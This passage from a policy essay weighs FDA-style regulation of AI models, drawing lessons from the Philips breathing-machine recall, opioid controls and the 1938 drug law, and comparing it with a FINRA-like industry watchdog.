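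Device plans cover changes that the maker intends to make, but an AI plan would also need to cover changes that outsiders cause. The water company developer could agree in advance that if any public program solved more than 35% of its hacking tasks, it would block network intrusion requests within a day, tell the regulator within five working days and finish new tests within a month. Nobody would have to negotiate these steps during an emergency. But the regulator would need the authority to enforce a good plan and reject a weak one, such as one that set the trigger at 90%.

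### Philips and the cost of waiting

These rules can take years to lead to a recall. In June 2021 Philips began recalling breathing machines, mostly for people with sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down and release particles and gases into the air that patients breathed. The recall eventually covered about 5.5 million machines worldwide. An FDA inspection later found that Philips had received complaints about the foam as early as 2015.

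Philips submitted only 30 reports to the FDA that it linked to the foam between 2011 and April 2021. From then until the end of September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 from all sources, including 561 that mentioned a death. These reports don't prove that the foam caused the deaths or injuries, and publicity encourages people to report. But given the later total, the early count was almost useless as a measure of the problem. An AI developer with 30 reports of suspicious use should be just as wary of its count.

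The repair was also slow. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA ordered Philips to do more to notify patients because many still hadn't heard about it. Some people couldn't just stop using their machines and had to weigh the risk from the foam against the danger of untreated breathing problems. In April 2024, a court-approved agreement barred Philips from selling new sleep apnoea machines in the US until it met a list of requirements.

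A developer could replace a closed model for 5.5 million users in a day, so it has less excuse for such delays, but its customers may not be able to move as fast. Sobande (2025), in *GPAI with Systemic Risks*, advises medical device makers to treat a general-purpose AI model as a critical component and its developer as a critical supplier. If the developer withdrew the model, the device maker might have to correct or remove its own products, and it would need a tested substitute so that patients' treatment could continue.

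### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several people have proposed giving AI a regulator like the FDA. According to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to go through a similar approval process. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system in which a company would need a regulator's approval, based on safety experiments, before marketing a frontier model and in some cases before developing one.

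The main argument for approval is that it changes companies' incentives. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have strong reasons to comply because they can't enter the market without the regulator's consent, whereas rich technology companies budget for fines. The FDA's history supports this. In 1916, officials acting under a 1906 law tested a product called snake oil and found it was mostly mineral oil. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the seller, Clark Stanley, paid a $20 fine.

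Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. This incentive could be a powerful way to enforce re-testing of AI models, because a regulator could refuse to consider a new model until its developer had finished the overdue tests on older ones.

The American government has rejected the idea of an "FDA for AI", according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that it would be a disaster. He said drugs can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He preferred to rely on existing laws, perhaps with more disclosure and audits, and to regulate products once their effects were better understood.

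The objection is strong against a review that takes years, but it doesn't apply to powers used only after release, because re-testing a model already on sale doesn't delay its launch. Sacks's preference for regulating products once people understand them also supports such powers, since a failed re-test shows something about the model that people didn't know at release. The 1906 law likewise let officials inspect and remove products already on sale, and Congress didn't add a review before sale until 1938.

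### General abilities and deliberate misuse

A harder objection is that a model, unlike a drug, has no stated purpose. The FDA can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure and what it does to the liver. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators have measured liver damage for decades and know what usually follows from it, but have no comparable indicators for catastrophic AI risks. They also doubt that regulators could define the product, since fine-tuning or a new agent program can change what a model does.

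A regulator could deal with part of this by approving a model against a fixed list of dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, without judging its thousands of ordinary uses. It could define the product as the weights together with the tools the developer supplies, and use a change plan for updates. The hobbyist's program would then be new evidence about an approved product, much like a newly discovered side effect. The list would still miss any danger nobody had thought to include. Drug regulators face that problem too, as the Tysabri infections showed, but they have patients and doctors who will report unexpected harms.

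The other serious objection is that drugs mostly hurt people by accident, while the worst AI harms would come from people who intend them. Drug regulators have some experience with deliberate misuse, because people abuse opioids. According to RAPS, the FDA used a REMS for long-acting opioids as an alternative to the tougher controls that some members of Congress wanted. The precedent isn't encouraging, because the programme relied heavily on training for doctors, and in 2020 the health department's inspector general found that the FDA couldn't show whether it was working. Still, an AI developer can refuse an individual request and watch what happens next, which a drug maker can't do once a pill has left the pharmacy. This answers the objection reasonably well for closed models, but not for published weights.

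Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the greatest obstacles. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and insurers, so a company would struggle to run one in secret. A developer can train or modify a model with far fewer witnesses, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators might notice them. An abandoned drug also usually endangers no one, whereas somebody could steal the weights of a model that its developer had decided not to release.

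### An industry watchdog as the alternative

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body like FINRA to vet AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis also favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls.

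Independent testing alone would be an improvement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies or by assessors they have chosen. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but the FDA sees the data and can reject the companies' conclusions.

FINRA has power over brokers because those who deal with the public generally have to join, and it can suspend or expel them. An AI body would have the same power over developers only if Congress made membership compulsory. If developers could resign, the body could find that a deployed model was far more dangerous than last assessed but be unable to make anyone act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such design choices would decide whether the regulator worked.

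Carpenter and Ezell expect any good system to develop gradually, as drug regulation did, but they warn that relying on gradual development is a poor plan for the most severe risks. Congress passed the 1938 law after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, killed more than 100 people. FDA inspectors spent weeks tracking down the remaining bottles. They were able to recover most of them because the maker had records of its shipments and nobody could copy the contents.
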